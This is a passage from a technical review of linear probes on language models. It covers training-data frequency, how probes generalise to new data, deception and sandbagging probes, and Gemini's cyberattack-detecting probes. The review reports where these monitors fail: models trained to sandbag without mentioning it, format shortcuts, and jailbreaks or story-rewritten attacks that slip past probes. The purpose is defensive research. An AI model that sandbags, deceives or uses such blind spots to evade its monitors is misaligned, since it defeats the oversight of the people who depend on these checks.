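Merullo and colleagues did not train probes. They used linear relational embeddings (LREs), which Hernandez and colleagues had applied to transformers in 2024. The method works on facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, plays, trumpet. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model has an activation s for the subject in a middle layer. The remaining layers turn it into a final activation o, from which the model predicts "trumpet". If F is this computation, then near any one subject s₁ it is approximately linear:

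$$F(s) \approx F(s_1) + J_1 (s - s_1)$$

J₁ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each entry of the output for a small change in each entry of s. An LRE averages this approximation over eight subjects of the same relation:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \left[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

The factor β corrects for a tendency of W to be too small, and Merullo and colleagues tuned it for each relation.

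A one-dimensional example shows when this works. Suppose F(s) = s², whose derivative is 2s, and β is 1. Averaging over s = 2 and s = 4 gives W = 6 and b = −10. At s = 3 the approximation gives 8, close to the true value of 9, but at s = 10 it gives 50 instead of 100. An LRE can therefore approximate a whole relation only if the model's computation is close to linear across all the subjects.

An LRE's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which it predicts the same token as the model. Merullo and colleagues prefer a second score, causality, because an early checkpoint that predicts one token for nearly every subject can have high faithfulness. To measure causality, they try to change the model's answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar". A pseudoinverse of W, which approximately reverses it, converts the desired change in o into a change in s. They add this change to the activation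 for Miles Davis and run the rest of the model. Causality is the share of edits that produce the intended answer.

A trained probe gets its weights from labels and can succeed using information that the model doesn't use. An LRE's matrix W is computed from the model's own derivatives, and high causality shows that the edited activation affects the answer. But W also has to produce every answer in the relation, which is harder than separating the classes, as a probe does. A probe could therefore succeed on a relation for which the LRE has low causality.

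### Co-occurrence and linearity

Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, both trained on Dolma, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. Their dataset had 25 factual relations, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They left one relation out of the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. For the OLMo models, they reconstructed the training batches and counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same sequence by each of eight checkpoints. For GPT-J, they had to count appearances in the same document, which gives slightly higher numbers because training splits long documents into several sequences.

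Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of a relation's average co-occurrence count. The correlation was lower for counts of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59). Merullo and colleagues also looked for the count above which average causality exceeded 0.9, which they treat as nearly perfectly linear:

| Model | Corpus | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | The Pile | 1,097 |
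| OLMo-7B | Dolma | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract swaps the first two figures. The three figures equal e^7.0, e^7.6 and e^8.4, so they probably come from round numbers on a logarithmic scale, and they are only precise enough to give as about 1,100, 2,000 and 4,400. Each is an average over a relation, so we can't infer from it how many mentions an individual fact needs. Some relations below the threshold also had high causality.

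The thresholds held throughout training. Relations common enough to pass the threshold in the first 41 billion tokens already had high causality at that point, about 2% of the way to the last checkpoint. An early checkpoint can therefore have good linear representations of common facts but not of rarer ones.

### Size and frequency together

OLMo-1B needed 2.2 times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B. A relation whose pairs co-occur 3,000 times on average is above the threshold for the 7B model but below the one for the 1B model, so a researcher who tested both might conclude that the relation needs a larger model. More text about the same facts might have been enough for the 1B model. For a relation with 50,000 co-occurrences, the two models would probably give similar results.

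If this holds more widely, the effect of model size on a probe depends on how common the probe's examples are. That could partly explain why truth error falls in Wu and Wei's results, since larger models may represent rarer facts well enough for a probe to use them.

Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish that model size has an effect. GPT-J is slightly smaller than OLMo-7B but needed only about half as many co-occurrences. The difference in counting can't explain this, because counting whole documents would raise GPT-J's figure. Something else about its corpus or training must matter.

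The correlation also does not show that repetition causes linearity, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not train models on altered corpora. Relations about countries, for example, are more common than relations about stars or company directors, but they also differ in other ways.

A model can evidently recall rare facts even when no single linear map covers them. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole corpus.

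### A weaker correlation on a newer model

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 relations from the same dataset on OLMo 3 7B. The rank correlation with faithfulness was only 0.46 for co-occurrence, compared with 0.57 for the object's frequency and 0.14 for the subject's frequency. These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.82, because they use faithfulness instead of causality, a partly different set of relations, and counts of whole documents, but they do show that the strength of the relationship depends on such choices.

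Faithfulness also depends on the number of possible answers. It was 0.92 for the relation that assigns landmarks to continents, where each answer had 189 landmarks on average, and 0.07 for people's fathers, where nearly every answer is different. With only a few possible answers, an LRE can often be right even if the subject's activation contains little about the answer. This is another reason not to compare scores between relations on frequency alone.

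Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor, which they call the entity lens. They put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for", used averaged Jacobians to see which words the subject's activation made more likely, and checked how highly the model's answer ranked among them. Each relation's median rank correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although the prompt doesn't mention the relation. Linearity may therefore depend on how strongly a name by itself makes the answer more likely. Frequent co-occurrence could be one cause, but they did not test this.

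Text counts are also an imperfect measure of how often a model saw a fact. Two names can appear in a document that never states how they are related, and a search for a name misses passages that refer to the person in another way. *LMEnt* (2025) counted mentions of entities instead of matching strings, and still found that frequency alone did not explain which facts a model learned and forgot. It suggests that when a fact is introduced and how it is mentioned may matter too.

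### Predicting word counts in another corpus

If linearity and frequency are related in a similar way in different models, one should be able to estimate a term's frequency from a model without seeing its corpus. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate frequency on one model and tested it on the other. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave the right answer. Another added LRE scores, including faithfulness and causality. They adjusted the predictions for the total number of training tokens and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the real count.

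| Method | Object count, GPT-J | Object count, OLMo-7B | Pair count, GPT-J | Pair count, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With LRE scores | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Probability and accuracy only | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Average count in the training data | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The strongest result is in the first column, where a forest trained on OLMo-7B and Dolma accurately estimated object counts in the Pile from GPT-J about twice as often as guessing the average did. In the other direction, the forest beat that baseline by only eight points, and the results in the table have spreads of 7 to 17 points. For co-occurrence counts on OLMo-7B, using the LRE scores was barely better than guessing the average.

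A factor of ten either way is also a wide margin, and some errors were much larger. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the forest estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method may be able to tell common terms from rare ones in an undisclosed corpus, but it is too unreliable to check how often a single name appears.

### Changing the training text

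A more direct test is to train similar models on different text and probe them all. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of text. They probed 12 versions of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, along with the released RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion. The probes covered ten properties, mostly grammar and word meaning. A curve fitted to the average score reached 90% of the possible improvement before 20 million words. Scores for syntax rose earliest, and those for meaning were still rising slightly after 100 million words.

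The exception was a task that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Its score rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training text, so a researcher who had only the models trained on less text might have concluded that language models of this kind don't represent this information. But the 30-billion-word model, unlike the others, also learned from news and web pages, so the amount of text may not be the only cause. The task was also noisy, and the probes apparently failed to learn it when Zhang and colleagues measured description length.

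The kind of text can matter as much as the amount. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) trained BERT models from scratch on seven small corpora, including film reviews, tweets and medical abstracts, then fitted probes for sentiment, toxicity or topic with 100 to 1,000 labels. When the corpus matched the task, the probes mostly did about as well as on the standard BERT, even though the film-review model was trained on 18 million words and the standard BERT on 3.3 billion. The exception was a corpus of short questions, which was too small at 56,000 words.

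Continuing the standard BERT's training on each small corpus raised some probe scores and lowered others. The change in score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with n-gram coverage, the share of short word sequences in the task's text that also appear in the added corpus. The correlation may partly reflect the choice of tasks, because individual words reveal a lot about topic and sentiment.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model needs toxic training text to represent toxicity. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus posts from the forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then fitted a toxicity probe to each attention head's output. Average probe accuracy was higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. The 95% interval for the difference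 was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The number of heads with especially high accuracy also grew.

The improvement is small, and only two training runs per mixture support it. The interval probably reflects variation between heads in the two compared models, so it doesn't account for differences between pretraining seeds. The model with 4chan posts also trained on over 5 billion more tokens. Training another model with the same amount of harmless forum text in place of the 4chan posts would show how much of the gain comes from toxicity.

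A toy experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how a feature's rarity in the training data could make it harder to probe. They trained small transformers with a width of 4 to represent 12 features, so the features had to share dimensions. They measured each feature's overlap as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. Rare features overlapped more than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. More overlap means more interference, so a rare feature may be harder to read even when the model represents it.

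The two versions of Pythia 1.4B, trained on the Pile with and without near-duplicates, had almost the same low score in Carmichael's test. But removing near-duplicates leaves the same kinds of text and changes only how often some passages occur. The score was also so low that a harmful change in the corpus could hardly have lowered it further. The result therefore provides little evidence about what happens when corpora differ in subject matter.

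### Similar outputs from different corpora

Models trained on different corpora can behave in very similar ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* compared over 1,400 checkpoints of models trained on the Pile or on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers and two other architectures. A word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour at the word level. The models also went through similar phases during training.

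That study measured the probabilities that models output, not their activations, so it doesn't show that a probe would give the same result on all of them. The constellation example, with its high accuracy but low causality, shows that probe results and outputs can differ. An average over ordinary English text also mostly reflects common words, whose frequencies are probably similar in both corpora. Two corpora are most likely to differ in rare facts, where frequency matters even for outputs. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in training, a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether OLMo could recall it.

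### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe may only mean that its examples were rare in the pretraining corpus. Suppose a probe can't tell from a company's name which industry it belongs to. Before concluding that the model doesn't represent industries, the researcher should count how often each company appears in the corpus together with words for its industry, then test the probe separately on companies with high and low counts. If it works on those with high counts, the model represents industries, and the overall score depends mainly on which companies the researcher chose. If it fails on both groups, rarity is a less likely explanation.

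Frequency can also make a probe seem to work when it doesn't. In Wu and Wei's truth dataset, a person's name probably appears more often with the organisation they served in than with the false alternative, so a probe might detect familiar pairings instead of truth. Testing it on true statements with rare pairings and false statements with common ones would separate the two, much as Li and Kim separated grammaticality from sentence probability.

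In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) used partial correlation to control for frequency across 70 relations in 11 models. They first measured how well a linear probe could read each relation, such as which continent a place is in. They then fine-tuned the model to give each answer an arbitrary new label, so that Paris became "crab" and Tokyo "zebra", and tested it on subjects left out of fine-tuning. Across relations, probe accuracy before fine-tuning correlated with success on this test at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. Controlling for how often the subjects appear in Dolma barely changed the correlation (0.85 to 0.91).

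This makes it unlikely that well-known subjects explain the result, but it doesn't rule out an effect of how often the facts themselves appeared in the training data. Mehri and Schütze counted only subjects, the measure that had almost no relationship to linearity on OLMo 3. They also took their counts from Dolma for all 11 models, though most were trained on other corpora. A poorly measured confound leaves part of its effect in the partial correlation, so co-occurrence counts from each model's own corpus would be a stronger control where that corpus is public.

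## Does a probe still work on text unlike its own training examples?

Changing only a probe's training set can make a good score disappear, as it did when Carmichael trained his error probe for Qwen2.5 7B on web text instead of Wikipedia. He compared the two training sets on seven models, testing both probes on C4, a large collection of web pages. On six of the seven models, the probe trained on C4 did much worse than the one trained on Wikipedia, even though it was tested on the same kind of text it was trained on.

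### Wikipedia and web text

| Model | Trained and tested on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on C4 | Trained and tested on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.155 | −0.010 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.223 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.159 | −0.046 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.190 | −0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.191 | −0.029 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.041 | −0.033 |

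Probes trained on Wikipedia kept 45% to 75% of their score when tested on C4. The 45% comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which had almost no signal to begin with; the other six models kept 50% to 75%. Carmichael calls the probe portable, even though none of the seven models reaches 0.21 on C4, his threshold for a healthy signal, and three are barely above his detection limit of 0.15.

He suggests that the C4 probes fail because web text is noisier and more varied, so the regression that removes confidence from the labels produces noisier labels and the probe doesn't settle on a stable direction. But random label errors alone are unlikely to cause this failure. If 30% of labels flip at random, the difference between the two class averages shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its direction, so the probe needs roughly six times as many examples for the same precision. On Qwen2.5 7B, the standard budget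 gives about 1.25 million tokens to fit 3,585 parameters. The Wikipedia probe also scores 0.191 on C4, which shows that a working direction exists.

A systematic error in the labels seems more likely. Ordinary regression is sensitive to extreme values, and web pages may contain more tokens with enormous losses, such as garbled text. These would shift the predicted loss for all the other tokens and so change many labels. The final score uses ranks, which extreme values hardly affect, so the probe could be learning a different quantity from the one the test measures. Computing the labels from ranks too would test this explanation. Neither explanation accounts for Phi-3 Mini, and Carmichael says he can't predict which models will succeed.

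These results don't fit his description of the signal as "an architectural property of the trained model, fixed upstream of any monitor." If he had trained every probe on C4, he would have concluded that six of these seven models lack the signal. The ranking of models also depends on the test text, since Mistral 7B comes first on Wikipedia and fifth on C4.

Probes trained on C4 fail even on models that have the signal, so a near-zero score from one training set can't show that a model lacks it. Llama 3.2 3B does score lowest on both texts when the probe is trained on Wikipedia. The comparison includes no Pythia models, so it's unclear whether Pythia 410M and 1.4B would score higher with a different probe training set.

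Carmichael also took a GPT-2 probe trained on Wikipedia and tested it on other kinds of text. It scored 0.288 on Wikipedia, 0.539 on Python code and 0.086 on OpenWebText. He suggests that code is easier because many errors there concern structure, such as when to close a bracket. OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's pretraining corpus, so testing on text similar to that corpus evidently doesn't guarantee a good score. This probe's score varied more across the three kinds of text than Wikipedia scores varied across all the models he tested.

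### Learning the format instead of the property

A probe uses whatever separates the classes in its training examples. Suppose activations record whether a response is deceptive (D = 1) or honest (D = −1), and whether it is conversational (F = 1) or multiple-choice (F = −1). If nearly all the deceptive training examples are conversational and nearly all the honest ones are multiple-choice, the probe can use either difference. If format is easier to read from the activations, the fitted score might be D + 2F. This score is 3 for deceptive conversations and −3 for honest multiple-choice answers, so it separates these two groups perfectly.

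On new data that is all multiple-choice, deceptive responses score −1 and honest ones −3. The AUROC is still 1, but a monitor with its threshold at zero would miss every deceptive response. If the new deceptive responses are multiple-choice and the honest ones are conversational, the deceptive ones score −1 and the honest ones 1. The AUROC is then 0, which is worse than guessing. A probe that partly tracks format can therefore rank honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

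*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is in real use. A standard probe classified more than 94% of real-use prompts as tests when they were written in the style of a benchmark, whichever layer it read. Probes trained on paired data, in which format did not predict the label, learned to distinguish the two contexts. But they still did not detect tests in general. Both kinds of probe classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models, as real use.

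Pairing works because the probe can't use anything the two texts share. Wu and Wei's minimal pairs apply the same idea to wording. But the probe can still use a cue that always accompanies the label, and testing on a new topic may not expose this. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe on Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on lies about one subject and tested on two others. All six combinations of training and test subject gave an AUROC of 1.000. But the lies about every subject were produced with the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. A harder test would train the probe on one way of eliciting lies and test it on another.

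### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers usually set aside a random fifth or so of their examples for testing. These come from the same sources as the training examples, so a probe that recognises the source can still do well. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which applies it to classifiers of malicious prompts, defines the score for dataset i as

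$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

Here 𝒟 is the full collection of datasets, and f is a classifier trained on all of them except Dᵢ. The researcher trains a new classifier for each choice of Dᵢ.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes of the intent behind a prompt, using Llama 3.1 8B and 29 datasets. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.918 on datasets left out of training, compared with 0.998 on datasets included in training. The average covers only the seven datasets that contain both classes. In the other 22, every example has the same label, so a probe can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. *Latent Undertow* concludes that the probes learn a mixture of intent and the surface features of each dataset.

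The test can't detect a shortcut that all the datasets share. If harmful requests were shorter than harmless ones in every dataset, a probe that measured only length would pass.

### Language proficiency across nine corpora

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) tests whether probes can predict a language learner's proficiency from an essay. The researchers used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine corpora, rated from beginner to advanced. They probed seven models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, all of them embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained five types of probe on every fifth layer and tested them first on a random 20% of the essays, held out from training, and then on a whole held-out corpus.

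They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

O_ij is the number of essays with rating i and prediction j, and E_ij is the number expected if ratings and predictions were unrelated. A prediction two levels off counts four times as much as one that is one level off. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions unrelated to the ratings give 0.

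The average score using activations fell from 0.587 on familiar corpora to 0.379 on new ones, a drop of about 35% (the paper says 37.9%). But the score of a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336. The activations' advantage over this baseline shrank by about 70%, from 0.141 to 0.043. A little of the advantage remained, so "fail" in the paper's title is slightly too strong.

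Part of the probe's score on familiar corpora probably came from recognising which corpus an essay belonged to. Nearly all the Italian essays are at the second or third of the five levels, while three-quarters of those in one English corpus are at the top two. A probe that identifies the Italian corpus can therefore predict the level fairly well without assessing the writing. Recognising the corpus no longer helps when the probe is tested on a single new one.

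It is harder to tell whether language, topic or the raters' standards caused the rest of the drop. Five of the nine corpora are the only ones in their language, so testing on a held-out corpus usually means testing on a new language too. Training on one of the two English corpora and testing on the other would keep the language constant, as would doing the same with the two Portuguese corpora.

Larger models did not solve the problem. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3 embedding model, averaged over layers and probe types:

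| Model size | Familiar corpora | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.626 | 0.384 |
| 4B | 0.661 | 0.372 |
| 8B | 0.643 | 0.352 |

When each probe type uses its best layer, the average on new corpora instead rises slightly with model size, from 0.427 to 0.453. But the best layer varies irregularly on new corpora, and finding it requires labelled essays from the new corpus, which the probe was supposed to make unnecessary.

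### Deception probes

A 2025 deception-probe method by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had AUROCs above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on that method. One researcher then reused three datasets from this line of work, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had written all the responses, and the smaller models only read them. The experiment therefore tested whether probes could recognise another model's deception in text, not whether they could detect a model's own.

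Each probe was trained on one dataset. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across all 30 tests on a dataset other than the probe's own, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses backwards on every model, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing the scores would raise these to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to reverse them would require labels from the new dataset.

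Again, the same-dataset score did not predict how well a probe worked on other text. On the three Llama models, the role-play probe's AUROC on role-play rose with model size, from 0.863 to 0.908 to 0.936. But on sandbagging, the largest Llama model's role-play probe had the lowest AUROC of all five models.

The sandbagging data also contained a shortcut. Most of the deceptive responses answered questions from a test of dangerous knowledge, while most of the honest ones answered questions from a general knowledge test. The source of the question alone separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.946. Probes trained on this dataset reached 0.99 or more even on the 1B model, possibly by detecting dangerous subjects.

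The probe's score also depends on which tokens it uses. On Llama 3.2 3B, the role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.221 on sandbagging when it averaged activations over the whole response, and 0.577 when it used only the last four tokens. Replacing every response with one standard sentence containing the same answer raised the whole-response score to 0.428 and lowered the last-four-token score to 0.385. Format therefore affects the result, but its effect depends on how the probe combines tokens, so format alone may not explain the backwards ranking.

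Natarajan and colleagues used a training method designed to avoid cues in the response itself. They instructed the model to act as an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same factual statement in both cases. They trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had received. The probe's input excluded the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe couldn't rely on whether the completed statement was true.

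A probe trained with the standard pair of instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten datasets of Gemma 2 9B's own responses. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe's worst result, 0.374, was on questions that the model could answer correctly but was pressured to lie about. Training a probe with instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697.

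Natarajan and colleagues conclude that different kinds of deception need different probes. When they chose the best of 23 instruction pairs for each dataset, the average AUROC rose to 0.797. That figure is inflated because they chose each pair by its score on the test data, and the highest of 23 scores will usually beat the standard pair's score partly by luck. A single pair chosen on separate examples averaged only 0.721.

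They also trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings and measured how much each setting affected the AUROC. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. The facts in the statements accounted for 2.5% and 4.5%, and the layer for 2.7% and 5.8%. These shares depend on how widely each setting varied, and on Gemma the comparison covered only three layers. Still, Llama was just as sensitive as Gemma to the wording of the training instructions, despite having almost eight times as many parameters.

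Probes can transfer poorly even when the activations contain the necessary information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* restricted probes on Llama 3.1 8B to a few of the directions along which the training activations varied most. With suitable directions, these probes did nearly as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Suitable directions are hard to find without labels from the new data, but a language model could identify some of them by judging each direction's most and least activating examples.

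### When the text already reveals the behaviour

A deception probe would be most useful when the text itself shows no sign of deception. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) or the model's written reasoning. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

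The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The sandbagging probe was therefore close to guessing when the model did not mention what it was doing.

However, these models differ from the original ones in more than what they write. Training may have taught them to give worse answers automatically, without any internal representation of doing so deliberately, which would leave nothing for the probe to detect. The result shows that good scores on revealing text don't carry over to behaviour that the text doesn't reveal, but it can't show whether a different probe would have succeeded.

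For some properties, a probe should use evidence in the text. An ICML talk on high-stakes interactions described probes that detect conversations whose text suggests a risk of serious harm. Trained only on synthetic conversations, they had an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. These probes transferred better than those for deception, possibly because a conversation's topic is legitimate evidence of its stakes.

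### Truth probes and larger models

Truth probes have also transferred fairly well. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B, using 18 datasets and eight fitting methods, and tested each probe on the other datasets. It divided each probe's accuracy by that of the best probe trained on the test dataset. From about a third of the way up the model, 36% of probes averaged more than 80% on this measure, and the best averaged 92.8%.

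A probe can recover 80% of the best probe's accuracy without doing better than chance. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is right 62% of the time, random guessing recovers 81% of its accuracy. If the best probe is right 95% of the time, recovering 80% means an accuracy of 76%. The average share recovered therefore depends on how difficult the datasets are.

In a comment on that work, a researcher who helped create some of the datasets reported that truth probes transferred better on larger Llama 2 models, comparing versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researcher also reported that linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the probe's direction for correlations between entries, was more accurate on familiar data but transferred worse than a simple difference between class averages. A probe chosen for its accuracy on familiar data could therefore transfer poorly.

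The improvement with size is encouraging, but it covers one model family and one property. The deception and proficiency results show no such pattern.

### Probes in deployment

The most detailed evidence from a deployed system comes from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested the probes on attacks hidden in prompts that were filled with code and close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

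| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention, scored by highest token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.8% |

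The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose each token of an attack scores 4 and every other token scores −1. If 100 attack tokens make up half of a short prompt, the average is 1.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 100 tokens leave the average at −0.999, and the probe doesn't flag the attack. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in a prompt this long the harmless tokens still outweigh the attack.

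Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring token solves that problem but can cause false alarms on long harmless prompts, where any one of hundreds of thousands of tokens might look suspicious. Rolling attention is a compromise that averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest result. It worked nearly as well as training on long prompts, which raised the training cost 22-fold.

These are error rates at one threshold, set on short prompts, so they don't show how well the linear probe ranks long ones. The probe also had few false alarms on long prompts, which suggests that nearly all long prompts scored low. With a separate threshold for long prompts, it might have caught some of the attacks.

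A language model instructed to look for attacks, without a probe, can also do worse on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones.

Kramár and colleagues used these findings to deploy probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly. Their chosen probe, rolling attention, handled one known shift in the input text but still missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

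### Does success on one new dataset predict success on another?

One unfamiliar dataset would be enough to test whether a classifier transfers if doing well on one meant doing well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using fine-tuned language models rather than probes. They fine-tuned models from three families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using at most 128 examples from one of two datasets. They then tested the models on seven other datasets at many points during training.

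A model that gets better at the task usually improves on all the datasets, so two test scores can correlate for that reason alone. Boglioni and colleagues therefore used partial correlation to control for performance on the training dataset, fitting flexible curves instead of straight lines. A positive partial correlation means that when a model does better on one new dataset than its performance on the training dataset predicts, it tends to do so on the other.

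The partial correlations between test datasets followed no general pattern, and their sign depended on the model. Between SciTail and RTE, the partial correlation was −0.93 on OLMo 2 7B, −0.74 on the 13B model and 0.61 on the 32B model. A researcher who tested only the 32B model might have used one dataset as a stand-in for the other, which would have been badly misleading for the two smaller models.

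Some of these reversals may be noise. All three models averaged between 53% and 57% on SciTail, where guessing gives 50%, so there was little above-chance accuracy to correlate. Successive points in a training run are also similar to each other, which can produce strong correlations by chance. But the average scores also varied widely between datasets. After fine-tuning on one dataset, OPT 30B was right 86.0% of the time on a closely related one and 49.7% on another, which is no better than guessing.

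Researchers could run the same analysis on probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with 57 different pairs of instructions and tested them on ten deception datasets. Correlating the probes' results across those datasets, after controlling for each probe's accuracy on held-out examples of its own training data, would show whether a deception probe that works on one new dataset is more likely to work on another.

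## Can a probe trained on one model be used on another?

Developers could avoid collecting labels again by reusing a probe on a new model, but copying the probe's weights usually fails because models can differ in width or store the same information along different directions. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that linear probes copied between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers.

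### Copying weights to a model's successors

Copying a probe can work between a base model and models fine-tuned from it, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos trained the probes to detect harmful requests on 450 prompts from XSTest, where harmless requests also contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Each probe was then applied unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of its base model: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on text written by its larger model R1.

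The probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. When the same probes were copied to the successors, their AUROCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17° to 35°. If each class formed a round cloud of the same size, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes after a rotation by θ, which is 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The copied probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w, which don't affect the score.

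The old threshold may fail even when AUROC is stable. On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound alarming, and those on the reasoning models flagged 38% to 68%. On the base models, the probes beat a text-only classifier by just 0.03 to 0.20, so part of what carries over may be sensitivity to alarming words. Copying a probe within a lineage isn't always safe, because Ravulapalli and Chadha's old probe became less accurate as OLMo 3 learned to write code.

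### Deriving the transferred probe

Using a probe on an unrelated model requires mapping one model's activations to the other's. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.10 between truth scores from Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Rotating one model's activations to match the other's improved the agreement, but not to the level found between related models.

A more flexible translation is an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Suppose model A has a probe and model B needs one. The researcher runs the same texts through both models and fits a map that predicts A's activations from B's:

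$$h_A \approx P h_B + p$$

P has one row for each entry of h_A and one column for each entry of h_B. Substituting this into A's probe gives

$$w \cdot h_A + b \;\approx\; w \cdot (P h_B + p) + b \;=\; (P^\top w) \cdot h_B + (w \cdot p + b)$$

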